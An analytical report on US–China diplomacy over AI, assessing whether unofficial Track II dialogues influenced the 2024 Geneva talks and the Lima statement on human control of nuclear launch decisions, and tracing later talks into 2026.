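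One reason for the lack of visible influence may be that the experts had spent years on autonomous weapons, escalation and human control, while the Americans in Geneva wanted to talk mainly about the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, observed three weeks after the talks that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, and that few were technical experts or came from industry. Such a group could not easily have helped officials explain why an advanced model might escape human control. The private meetings between AI companies and Chinese experts in 2023 were closer to the subject, but no public evidence connects them with the preparations for Geneva.

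In addition, the Thailand group's known official contacts were at the Pentagon, which does not appear on the American list for Geneva. Any conclusions from the group's own meeting that May came too late for the officials to use.

The experts could at least have warned their governments about the disagreement in Geneva. The Geopolitechs writer, who had attended several expert discussions in the preceding months, found the same division there. The Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took the catastrophic risks of advanced AI seriously, while most of the Chinese cared more about their country's right to develop the technology and about the limits of American sanctions. Either no such warning reached the American delegation, or the delegation heard one and still hoped for a better meeting.

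Unofficial dialogue can correct a misunderstanding, but it can do much less about a government that has decided to use a meeting on AI safety to protest against export controls. Sullivan has suggested that Chinese officials in Geneva partly misunderstood the American concerns and partly preferred to talk about something else. He told the Los Angeles Times that they found the talk of losing control of AI "a bit abstract", and also that they naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was as ignorant of the risks as it claimed. If there was a misunderstanding, years of unofficial meetings had failed to prevent it.

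Defenders of Track II can reply that experts may help make official talks possible without controlling how they go. Only governments can choose their delegates and agree on an agenda, and the groundwork that Hass found missing was diplomatic, so it would be unreasonable to blame the experts for a bad meeting.

But this reply also limits the credit the experts can take. If they helped make the Geneva meeting possible, they did so by helping to bring about the Woodside agreement, and the evidence for that is weak. The organisers of the unofficial talks had also hoped to make the governments more confident in dealing with each other. The officials had a civil first meeting, and in June Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that Washington wanted to continue. The experts may have contributed a little to that, but the governments had also recently dealt with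 each other at Bletchley and in March, when they co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI.

Experts may also be too hopeful about what officials can achieve. In 2026 Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China, and six people involved in Track II or AI safety, to rate 12 possible subjects for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every subject. The sample was tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, and the survey took place two years after the Geneva meeting. Still, that meeting makes the former officials' pessimism easier to understand, because the two sides came to discuss different subjects,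 runaway AI and chips.

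## What did the nuclear statement commit the two countries to?

The Lima statement takes up one sentence in the American summary of the meeting and part of a sentence in the Chinese one. According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese readout, which Xinhua's reporters Han and Yang filed from Lima, ends a long sentence on AI governance with the same idea: 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 (roughly, "should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons").

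The Chinese text can also be read as "should maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which would cover the use itself as well as the decision. The Chinese foreign ministry's English version, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), resolves the ambiguity. Its wording is the same as the American one, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. This difference probably means little, because the Chinese clause has no verb corresponding to either word.

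A few hours later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a second document, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in which a spokesperson listed the "common understandings" from the meeting. Its passage on AI is almost identical to the American one.

| Text | How it introduces the nuclear principle | Mentions the risks of AI systems? | Calls for prudence in military AI? |
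|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "affirmed the need" | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese readout | 应 ("should") | No | No |
| Ministry's English version of the readout | "stressed the need" | No | No |
| Ministry spokesperson's overview | "affirmed the need" | Yes | Yes |

The ministry published the missing points the same day, so it probably left them out of the main readout to emphasize other points, not because Beijing disagreed with them.

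None of the four versions mentions AI in the nuclear clause, so the link to AI comes from the surrounding passage. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the link explicit by adding the words "instead of AI". The official wording would also exclude a simple automatic system that fired whenever its sensor readings met a fixed condition.

### No signed text

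The presidents signed nothing on the subject. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan told reporters that the American readout would present the principle as an agreement, but a readout has no articles, starting date, or procedure for complaints or withdrawal. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, pointed out in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* that the statement was not binding and that a formal agreement might never follow. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observed that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow an AI that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but had still not formally committed to renouncing one.

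The presidents also affirmed a need to "maintain" human control, which implies that both countries already had it. Neither promised to remove a system, change a procedure or tell the other anything about its forces, so each government could comply by continuing its existing practices.

### Which steps does the statement cover?

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a longer process. The table gives a simplified version for a country that thinks it may be under attack. The real procedures are partly secret and differ between the two countries.

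| Step | What happens | What AI might do | Does the Lima statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars detect a possible missile launch | Pick out missiles from other sources of heat or movement | No |
| Warning assessment | Staff judge whether the attack is real and how large it is | Combine the data and estimate how certain the warning is | No |
| Options | Planners match weapons to targets | Update and rank the plans | No |
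| Advice | Commanders and advisers brief the leader | Predict how the enemy would respond | No |
| Order | The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Make the decision | Yes |
| Transmission | Staff confirm that the order is genuine and send it to the forces | Route messages around damaged links | In part |
| Execution | Crews launch the weapons | Replace some of the crew's work | In part |

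The statement must cover the sending and carrying out of launch orders to some extent, because humans would no longer control the decision if software could invent an order, alter one or launch without one. But the wording does not require a human crew to carry out a genuine order once a leader has given it.

The statement doesn't cover the first four steps, where armed forces have the most use for AI. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted a US government commission that in 2021 described how the military finds and hits targets. Data passes from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon, and the commission expected AI to automate some of the stages in between. Kimball also quoted two commanders of US nuclear forces, neither of whom described anything that the Lima statement rules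 out. One said in October 2024, the month before the Lima meeting, that advanced AI provided "decision advantage" and improved deterrence. The other said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped interpret vast streams of data.

Chinese scholars have noticed the same gap. In the volume by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian argued that managing the AI that militaries are embedding at many points in large systems of people and machines is a harder strategic problem than AI "controlling the button". In the same volume, Sun Chenghao called the Lima statement a clear red line. The description fits the launch order, but not the steps that lead up to it.

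### A launch that would comply

Suppose that sunlight reflected from high clouds appears to a satellite as several bright sources of heat in a rival's missile fields. An AI system compares them with past launches and wrongly reports, with 98% confidence, that missiles are on their way. A second system calculates that the missiles will destroy most of the country's own land-based missiles, ranks three responses and recommends the largest. The president has six minutes to decide. The advisers on the call have seen the same display as the president, nobody has time to examine the original data, and the president approves the launch.

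The president could have refused to launch, so a human controlled the decision in the ordinary sense. The launch therefore complies with the Lima statement, even though a machine's mistake started a nuclear war, the kind of disaster the statement was meant to prevent. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) listed decisions based on wrong information among the ways such a war could begin, and a leader's belief that an attack is coming among the reasons to strike first. An AI system can lead a leader to believe this even if it has no authority to launch.

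Even a very accurate warning system would be dangerous if people trusted every alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system examines 1,000 events a day and mistakes one in every 100,000 harmless events for an attack. It would raise a false alarm about every 100 days. If a real attack came once in a century, there would be about 365 false alarms for each real one. Other sensors and sceptical staff have to catch these errors during the warning assessment. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, did so when a satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. The Lima statement does not require anyone to check warnings as Petrov did.

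AI could also reduce the danger in this example. A better system might recognise the sunlight and cancel the alarm, or identify a real attack sooner and give the president more time to think. But a military might use the extra time to act faster instead. Kimball warned that the speed AI makes possible could endanger human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it.

### What did the governments leave undefined?

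Neither government explained what it meant by human control. The president in the example had the final say but depended on AI for almost everything he or she knew about the attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI shortens the available time so much that they have no alternative. A strict definition might require a source of information independent of the AI and enough time to question the warning. The American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had written a fairly strict definition for weapons in general, but the presidents did not adopt it.

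The statement also doesn't specify which human must be in control. It would permit a leader to delegate the decision to a general or a submarine captain. It is also unclear when the human must decide. A leader might order a system in peacetime to retaliate automatically if it detected an attack. A human would have made that decision, perhaps years earlier. The word "maintain" suggests that control must continue up to the moment of use, but a government that wanted such a system could argue otherwise.

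In Lima, the presidents affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review was broader. It requires a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons, which covers warning, advice, transmission and launch. It also names the president as the person who decides. The document adopted at a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul is similarly broad, with a pledge to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear use. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the document and that China did not.

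The fuller American wording might not have stopped the launch in the example, because an officer who glanced at the AI's warning and passed it on would count as a human in the loop. But the military would have to put someone in that role, and Congress or a foreign government could ask what that person was able to check.

The governments also said nothing about verification. Sullivan later explained that it would be difficult because missiles and warheads have detectable signatures and can be counted, while algorithms are much harder to count, and it is harder still to discover everything a given algorithm can do. Satellite photographs can reveal a new missile silo, but not whether a computer in an underground command centre is advising the staff or acting in their place. Engineers could also change the software without any visible sign, so each country has to take the other's word.

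A government can at least examine its own systems without its rival's cooperation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold "fail-safe reviews", which are regular, independent checks for ways that its weapons could go off by accident or be used by mistake or without authority. It argues that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the belief that engineers can test a system adequately before it enters service. The rival would gain little reassurance from a review, though, unless it learned something about the results. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for the states to go further and use cooperative agreements to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

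### Was the statement worth having?

There is a good case that the statement required almost no change from either country. Neither is known to have planned to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons, and the United States already had a stricter rule. A year earlier, Breaking Defense had reported that China seemed receptive to renouncing AI control of nuclear weapons, and that experts saw this as a likely point of agreement. The statement also did not restrict the uses of AI in warning and planning, which might have been difficult to give up.

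In reply to this objection, Sullivan accepted that the principle looked like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", since few reasonable people would want AI to control nuclear weapons, but he wrote that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing". He described Chinese officials as inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Beijing would be seen to differ from Moscow if it agreed to the principle with Washington.

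Sullivan was defending his own work, but events before Lima partly support him. China had stayed out of the Seoul document only two months earlier. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never made this statement before. On the day, Sullivan claimed only that the two countries had never made it together.

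China's absence from the Seoul document does not prove that the Lima wording was a real concession. China may have objected to the broader nuclear language in Seoul, or to something else in the document, and then accepted a less demanding version in Lima. Chinese officials were also already aware of the general danger. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation. The new element in Lima was China's willingness to endorse a specific nuclear principle alongside the United States.

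Sullivan presented the statement as a beginning, telling reporters in Lima that "you need to start somewhere" with basic principles. He described it as nuclear risk reduction, which aims to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. He would not predict any further steps. Sun also saw the statement as a foundation. He suggested that other nuclear powers could adopt the principle, and that the United States and China could extend it to other strategic weapons once experts had discussed which ones.

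The statement barely limited what either military could do with AI. It was more useful as a precedent. An American official asking how a Chinese warning system keeps humans in control can now start from a statement that Xi has endorsed, and a Chinese official can do the same with the Americans. The principle also outlasted Biden's presidency. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

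## Did unofficial talks lead to the November 2024 nuclear statement?

Unofficial dialogue is more likely to explain the Lima statement than to explain either of the earlier outcomes. Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had agreed on almost the same principle at least seven months before the presidents did. The Chinese government refused to accept it that spring but endorsed it in November. The US government had adopted the principle in 2022 and had been pressing China to follow, so it is unlikely to have got the idea from the experts. If the experts made a difference, they probably did so by making an American proposal easier for Chinese officials to accept.

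### What the participants have claimed

Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the dialogue, appears to have gone further than anyone else connected with it in crediting it for the statement. At the January 2025 webinar, he praised the presidents for keeping nuclear decisions under human control and said that this progress "came from the publication of a common glossary", according to the Brookings Institution transcript. He argued that two countries that use words differently can fail to understand each other when decisions happen almost instantly.

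The glossary probably did not lead to the statement. Brookings published it in August 2024, when officials had already been negotiating the statement for most of a year. The officials could have seen drafts, but the glossary does not cover nuclear command. Forrest, who had paid for the work, was pleased with it but gave no sign of knowing how either government had made its decision.

Kahl, who led the American team, was more careful. He said that agreement on human control of nuclear launch decisions had "come to light" in the dialogue, and then that he and his colleagues were "proud to say" the presidents had endorsed the principle. He did not say that the first led to the second. "Come to light" suggests that the agreement already existed, so Kahl may have meant that the experts discovered a view they shared, not that one team persuaded the other. Opening remarks at a webinar can't support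 much interpretation. Still, Kahl was about to introduce the dialogue's funder, so he had good reason to mention any evidence that the dialogue had influenced the presidents. He offered none, though he may have known things that he could not share.

Chris Meserole's theory is that new rules should start with the two leading powers and then spread. He said there was now "some evidence" that it was credible, but did not say what the evidence was. If he meant the Lima statement, it does not fit his theory well, because the nuclear principle began with the United States, Britain and France and reached the US–China relationship later. Nor has the principle obviously spread from there. In the CISS volume of June 2026, Sun Chenghao was still proposing that Beijing and Washington encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, although Britain and France had made a broader commitment four years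 earlier.

Xiao Qian claimed the least for the dialogue. She thought it had met its original aims of building understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had made its progress "to some degree limited". She did not mention the Lima statement, issued eight weeks earlier. She wanted the work to continue partly because governments might not be ready to discuss the subject directly.

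Other Chinese accounts are similarly cautious about crediting the dialogue with the statement. Xu's *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (2025), a report on the webinar in the state newspaper China Daily, quoted Kahl on the history of the dialogue and presented the glossary as a key outcome. It left out his remark about the presidents. In the 2026 volume by Xiao and colleagues, Sun attributed the nuclear consensus to Xi and Biden and called Track II an "important supplementary channel". The introduction to CISS's Chinese edition lists 14 rounds of dialogue and the glossaries among the project's achievements, but not the nuclear statement. Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a Chinese-language podcast hosted by Xiao, had a segment on whether Track II dialogues are "merely empty talk". The published outline lists the next segments as shared vocabulary and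 the experience that companies can contribute, and does not mention Lima.

This silence is only weak evidence against influence, because the Chinese scholar and the state newspaper would probably have left out the dialogue even if it had mattered. A Chinese scholar has good reason to credit Xi with his own decisions, and a state newspaper would be unlikely to suggest that an American think tank had helped shape China's nuclear policy.

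The Americans' restraint is harder to explain this way. On the Brookings Institution podcast in July 2026, Hass asked Edelman how he would answer people who are cynical about Track II. It was an obvious time to bring up the Lima statement, but Edelman talked about deniability and officials' lack of time, and neither man mentioned Lima.

### The official path

Officials had been pursuing the principle for about two years before the presidents endorsed it.

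| Date | Governments | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The United States, Britain and France commit themselves to human control of nuclear use | |
| June 2023 | Sullivan proposes the principle to the other nuclear powers on the UN Security Council | |
| November 2023 | The Woodside summit produces no nuclear principle | |
| January 2024 | | Webster and Hass recommend the principle as an early success for the official talks |
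| 5 April 2024 | | Brookings reports the experts' understanding |
| 2 May 2024 | A US official publicly asks China and Russia to match the American commitment | |
| 14 May 2024 | China reportedly rejects the principle at the Geneva talks | |
| July 2024 | China suspends arms control talks with the United States | |
| 30 August 2024 | | Brookings publishes its glossary |
| September 2024 | China does not adopt the Seoul document on military AI | |
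| October 2024 | A US memorandum forbids the use of AI to get around nuclear launch procedures | A new unofficial dialogue on nuclear safeguards holds its first meeting |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima statement | |

The American effort ran into difficulty even among friendly governments. In February 2023 the State Department included the human-control commitment it had made with Britain and France in a declaration on military AI that it hoped many countries would join. It had removed the passage by November. According to Breaking Defense, Bonnie Jenkins, the department's ambassador-at-large for arms control, said many governments had welcomed the passage. But she said that AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion, and that the passage might have kept some countries from joining.

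In a June 2023 speech to the Arms Control Association, a non-profit group in Washington, Sullivan tried to draw China into nuclear talks. China was then refusing even to discuss limits on its nuclear forces. Deccan Herald reported that Sullivan wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to begin with basic measures against accidental conflict, such as advance notice of missile tests, crisis channels and "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons".

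Before the Woodside summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to engage China directly on limiting AI in nuclear command. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the two governments might not be ready for a formal agreement, and they did not reach one at the summit.

Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, made the May 2024 appeal, telling reporters that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to The Edge Malaysia. Twelve days later, Tarun Chhabra led the American delegation at the Geneva talks. In June, he told a conference that China did not agree with the American position. The Washington Times (2024) reported that during the talks Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces.

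Chhabra attended the Geneva talks, so this account is better evidence than the later press report that the talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. The subject probably came up, and the Chinese side rejected it. Some doubt remains because the newspaper places the rejection in Geneva in its own words, without quoting Chhabra on that point.

At the same conference, Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, was a little more hopeful. He said that China was avoiding any discussion that might suggest it was prepared to limit its growing arsenal, but that it might be willing to talk about other nuclear issues. He included AI among them because both countries understood "on some level" the problems it posed for nuclear command.

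The next month, China suspended its official arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. There had also been no official AI talks since Geneva, so the private channel between Sullivan and Wang Yi was the most likely place to negotiate the principle. At a press conference in Beijing at the end of August, Sullivan described an "extended engagement" with Wang going back to early 2023 (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024).

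In October, the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum that barred the use of AI to get around existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media. The rule applied only to the United States, but it may have helped the negotiation because the Americans could point to their own recent rule when they asked China to make a promise.

### Sullivan's account

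Sullivan has given the fullest public account of the negotiation, but his estimates of its length differ. In his January 2026 essay, he wrote that it took more than a year. The following month, in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), he said "nearly a year". The longer estimate would mean the two sides were already discussing the principle before Woodside, and the shorter one that they began soon afterwards. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) refers to "a year of grinding diplomacy". By any of these estimates, officials were working on the statement before Brookings made the experts' understanding public in April 2024.

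Sullivan attributed the difficulty to Chinese distrust and to Russia's opposition to similar language elsewhere. Russia may have had a practical reason to object. The Washington Times noted that Perimeter, a Soviet system that can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead, reportedly remains in use.

Sullivan considers Track II valuable and wants it to continue, but he doesn't credit it for the Lima statement, and the events he describes all took place between officials. Other observers also treat the statement as a product of official diplomacy. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the statement the most significant advance in the governments' talks on AI.

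Sullivan's account counts against any large role for the experts on the American side, because he was responsible for the negotiation and would probably have known. But he was arguing in his essay that governments must talk to each other directly, so he had little reason to dwell on outside help. His account is less informative about Beijing, because Chinese experts might have persuaded Chinese officials without his ever finding out. When a reporter in Lima asked how Beijing's stance had changed since it declined to join the Seoul document, Sullivan replied that he couldn't speak to Chinese decision-making (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). When then asked whether China's position had moved, he said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and there was one now.

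### Why did China agree?

China's acceptance is puzzling mainly because the principle seems easy to accept. Joe Wang, the former US official who spoke to Breaking Defense before Woodside, thought "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to it. Leaders who guard their authority have a strong interest in keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves.

Beijing nevertheless had reasons to refuse. Its arsenal had grown from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500 in January 2024, according to an estimate that RSIS cites, and it did not want talks that might lead to limits. Even a harmless sentence about nuclear weapons could look like the start of such talks. China also dislikes agreeing to American wording. Zhao told Breaking Defense that China often resists endorsing "responsible" military practices because it considers the word politically charged.

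Distrust of the United States is enough to explain the refusal. A more troubling possibility is that some Chinese planners wanted to keep the option of automatic retaliation, though there is no public evidence that Beijing was considering it. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might hope to deter one by having computers ready to strike back, and China's forces are vulnerable enough for this to have some appeal.

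Existing policy can't by itself explain why China changed its answer, because Chinese practice probably stayed the same between May and November, while three other things changed.

The text became easier to accept because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, unlike the broader American commitment and the Seoul document. This is probably the most important of the three changes, because it removed most of the practical drawbacks of accepting the text.

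The setting also changed, from Seoul, where China would have been one of dozens of countries adopting a document that the United States supported, to Lima, where Xi made the statement as Biden's equal. The statement appeared alongside other examples of the two countries' cooperation on AI, including their resolutions at the United Nations. This suited China's government, which wants other countries to see it as a leader in AI governance. For future agreements, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there may be more room for cooperation where AI and nuclear weapons meet than in other nuclear matters, and that proposals should take account of what Beijing might accept as a global leader in AI.

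Finally, Biden was about to leave office, as Donald Trump had won the presidential election eleven days before the Lima meeting. Xi could give Biden a small success without bargaining with his administration over what came next, and could show Trump's that China was willing to cooperate. The Americans also had a deadline, since this was the presidents' last planned meeting. But an agreement with a departing president was worth less to Beijing, because nobody knew whether Trump would honour it. The transition helps explain why the statement came in November, but the negotiation had begun long before anyone knew who would win.

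These changes and a year of persistence by American officials are enough to explain the statement, even if no expert had discussed it.

### Was the policy itself in dispute?

MacCarthy and Schonander think that each government had decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, without making its decision depend on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated only "the timing and context of the announcement". If so, the experts could not have changed China's policy, and could at most have made Beijing more willing to announce it alongside Washington.

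MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about the underlying policy. The presidents affirmed a need to "maintain" human control, and according to GZERO Media, China had earlier resisted declaring this publicly. China could have already been following the policy while refusing to promise the United States that it would.

But the two governments must have negotiated more than the timing and the context. Chhabra said that China did not agree with the American position, and the final text was narrower than the commitment Washington had been asking others to match, so somebody had to decide what to leave out. MacCarthy and Schonander also do not cite anyone who took part, and their account supports their main argument that future AI talks should be an exchange of good practice without bargaining.

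### Whose idea was it?

The experts could have given the principle to the US government only if they agreed on it before the government committed to it. That is possible, since nobody has said in which round they agreed, but the first public record of their understanding came two years after the American commitment.

The claim is more plausible for Beijing than for Washington. Chinese experts had accepted the principle before Xi endorsed it, and CISS was sending reports on the dialogue to government departments. In its summary of the July 2026 podcast, the Brookings Institution describes the dialogue as a place to explore issues before governments have fully developed their positions. On nuclear control, that description could fit the Chinese government but not the American one.

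The wording of these four texts provides one small clue, because they express the same general idea but differ in how much they would place under human control.

| Text | What humans must control |
|---|---|
| US, British and French commitment, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Sullivan's speech, June 2023 | "command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons" |
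| Brookings commentary, April 2024 | "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The presidents' statement is closer to the experts' version than to either official one. The statement and the experts' version both cover only the decision, not the steps before it, and both use the phrase "decision to use nuclear weapons". We would expect this kind of resemblance if the negotiators had borrowed from the experts.

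We would also expect similar wording if the officials had not borrowed from the experts. When Chinese officials refused the broad American formula, the natural next step was to cut it down to the part that nobody could reasonably oppose, and there are few ways to write that in English. Chhabra used very similar words in June 2024 when he said that autonomous systems should not get near "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". The opening words of the Lima principle, "maintain human control", also appear in the 2022 commitment. In the Brookings Institution's account, the experts' version also says that humans must "be responsible for" the decision and specifies that "AI-enabled systems" must not make it. The presidents' sentence contains neither of these distinctive features. The wording is therefore only weak evidence of borrowing.

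There is better evidence that ideas moved in the other direction, from the US government to the experts. Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official when it adopted the principle in 2022, and he joined the dialogue after leaving. Reporters already knew that the White House wanted the principle when Webster and Hass recommended it in January 2024. The RSIS commentary that proposed the principle as a subject for future talks cited the State Department's appeal. RSIS was not part of the dialogue, but its commentary shows that outside experts could pick up the idea from the US government.

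The American experts considered the problem without prompting from their government, since the group's first crisis scenarios already included nuclear use. Most likely, the experts developed a general concern on their own and adopted the specific principle after it became US policy. If so, their agreement showed that Chinese experts were willing to accept an American position, not that the group had discovered the principle independently and officials later confirmed it.

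### The best case for a modest role

Even if the principle came from Washington, the dialogue could have helped convey it to Beijing, much as Pugwash may have helped convey the American case against missile defence to Moscow.

The case that unofficial talks led to the statement begins with Beijing's distrust, which American diplomats could do little to reduce by repeating the proposal. Chinese scholars were in a better position because they had spent years working through imagined crises with Americans. They could tell their government that the Americans took the danger seriously and were not just looking for a way to limit China's arsenal, and that a promise about the final decision to use nuclear weapons would not restrict China's other military uses of AI.

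The dialogue may also have been useful to the Americans. A negotiator who heard China refuse the broad principle in May could learn from the commentary published in April that well-connected Chinese experts had accepted a narrower one. This was some reason to propose the narrower principle, though it didn't prove that the Chinese government would agree.

The experts kept meeting while China's position was changing. They held their ninth round in February 2024 and had completed two more by early January 2025. Given their usual pace, at least one of those two probably took place between the Geneva talks and the Lima meeting. Unofficial contact may also have become more useful to both governments after official arms control talks were suspended in July 2024.

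Another group began work in October 2024, weeks before the presidents met. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) describes a series of meetings on the safeguards that prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. Serving Chinese officials attended the second meeting, in 2025. The first meeting was too late to have inspired the Lima statement, though it might have helped reassure anyone in Beijing who still had doubts.

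The Geneva talks in May are the main difficulty for this argument. If Chinese officials rejected the principle there, the experts' earlier agreement had not been enough to persuade them. Those who believe the dialogue had influence can reply that governments are slow, or that Chinese officials were refusing the broad American version and not the one their own experts had approved. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that the statement owed more to the officials who shortened the text and to the presidents' approaching deadline.

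Chinese officials had other sources of reassurance. Wang Yi could question Sullivan in person. American policy had been public for two years, and the October memorandum was a more convincing sign of American intentions than a retired official's opinion. A report from CISS might have reassured Chinese officials further, particularly those who did not attend Wang's meetings.

Reassurance of this kind is therefore plausible but undocumented. The claim would be strong only if a Chinese official remembered using the experts' work that autumn, or a paper from Beijing cited it. No such official has come forward, and one who wanted to might not be free to discuss a decision about nuclear weapons.

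## What followed the talks and the statement?

The Geneva talks were supposed to be the first of a series, but the two governments did not hold another formal meeting on AI for 28 months. The US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier led the next discussion in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. The governments have since agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents, but they have not announced any shared rules or procedures for putting the Lima statement into practice.

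| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks |
| 16 November 2024 | Lima statement |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump succeeds Biden |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea |
| 19 May 2026 | After Trump's visit to Beijing, China announces a new government dialogue on AI |
| 19–20 September 2026 | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI during trade talks in New York |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi's state visit to Washington, where the governments agree on an incident channel |
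| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, China |

### No second round under Biden

The two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks after Geneva, according to an earlier report listed in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The second round had not taken place when Biden left office, and neither government is known to have explained why.

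The American election is a likely reason Beijing did not send another delegation. By the autumn of 2024, any promise Biden's officials made about AI might have lasted only a few months, so Beijing had little to gain from more talks. China had also suspended arms control talks in July.

Sullivan and Wang Yi also needed a second round less because they were already producing the Lima statement through their private channel. The first meeting gave little reason to repeat the format, since the two sides had mostly talked past each other.

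### From Busan to Beijing

Many people expected Trump to restart the talks after he returned to office. Geopolitechs describes his administration as "relatively lukewarm" about them and more interested in negotiating over chip exports and computing power.

In Busan, Xi listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, but no talks followed. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), begins with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies. Talks on AI had been attractive at Woodside partly because the leaders had little else to announce, whereas in Busan they had a trade deal.

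Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping faced calls to discuss military AI, which the United States had used more extensively than ever in its war with Iran. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese analysts expected them to concentrate on broader political issues, such as communication channels that could stop a crisis from escalating. The newspaper said they might also discuss the Lima understanding in more detail, but neither government has reported that they did.

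China was the first to announce a result. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. Geopolitechs pointed out that the White House had not yet formally announced one. The White House had published a summary of the visit two days before Guo's announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which opens with the leaders' agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

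Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but then added that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting the most powerful models.

Bessent was talking about criminals and terrorists, whom both governments want to stop. They can discuss that danger without revealing anything about their nuclear forces. The presidents' Lima statement, by contrast, concerns what the two governments do with their own weapons, so each has to trust the other's account of its most secret systems.

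The two governments' roles had also reversed since 2024. Biden's officials had pressed a reluctant Beijing to discuss AI safety, but in 2026 Beijing was quicker than Washington to publicise the agreement, and the American president had doubts.

### What did the governments agree in September 2026?

Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade negotiations, met in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. Lonergan writes that US officials proposed a dialogue that would also let the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

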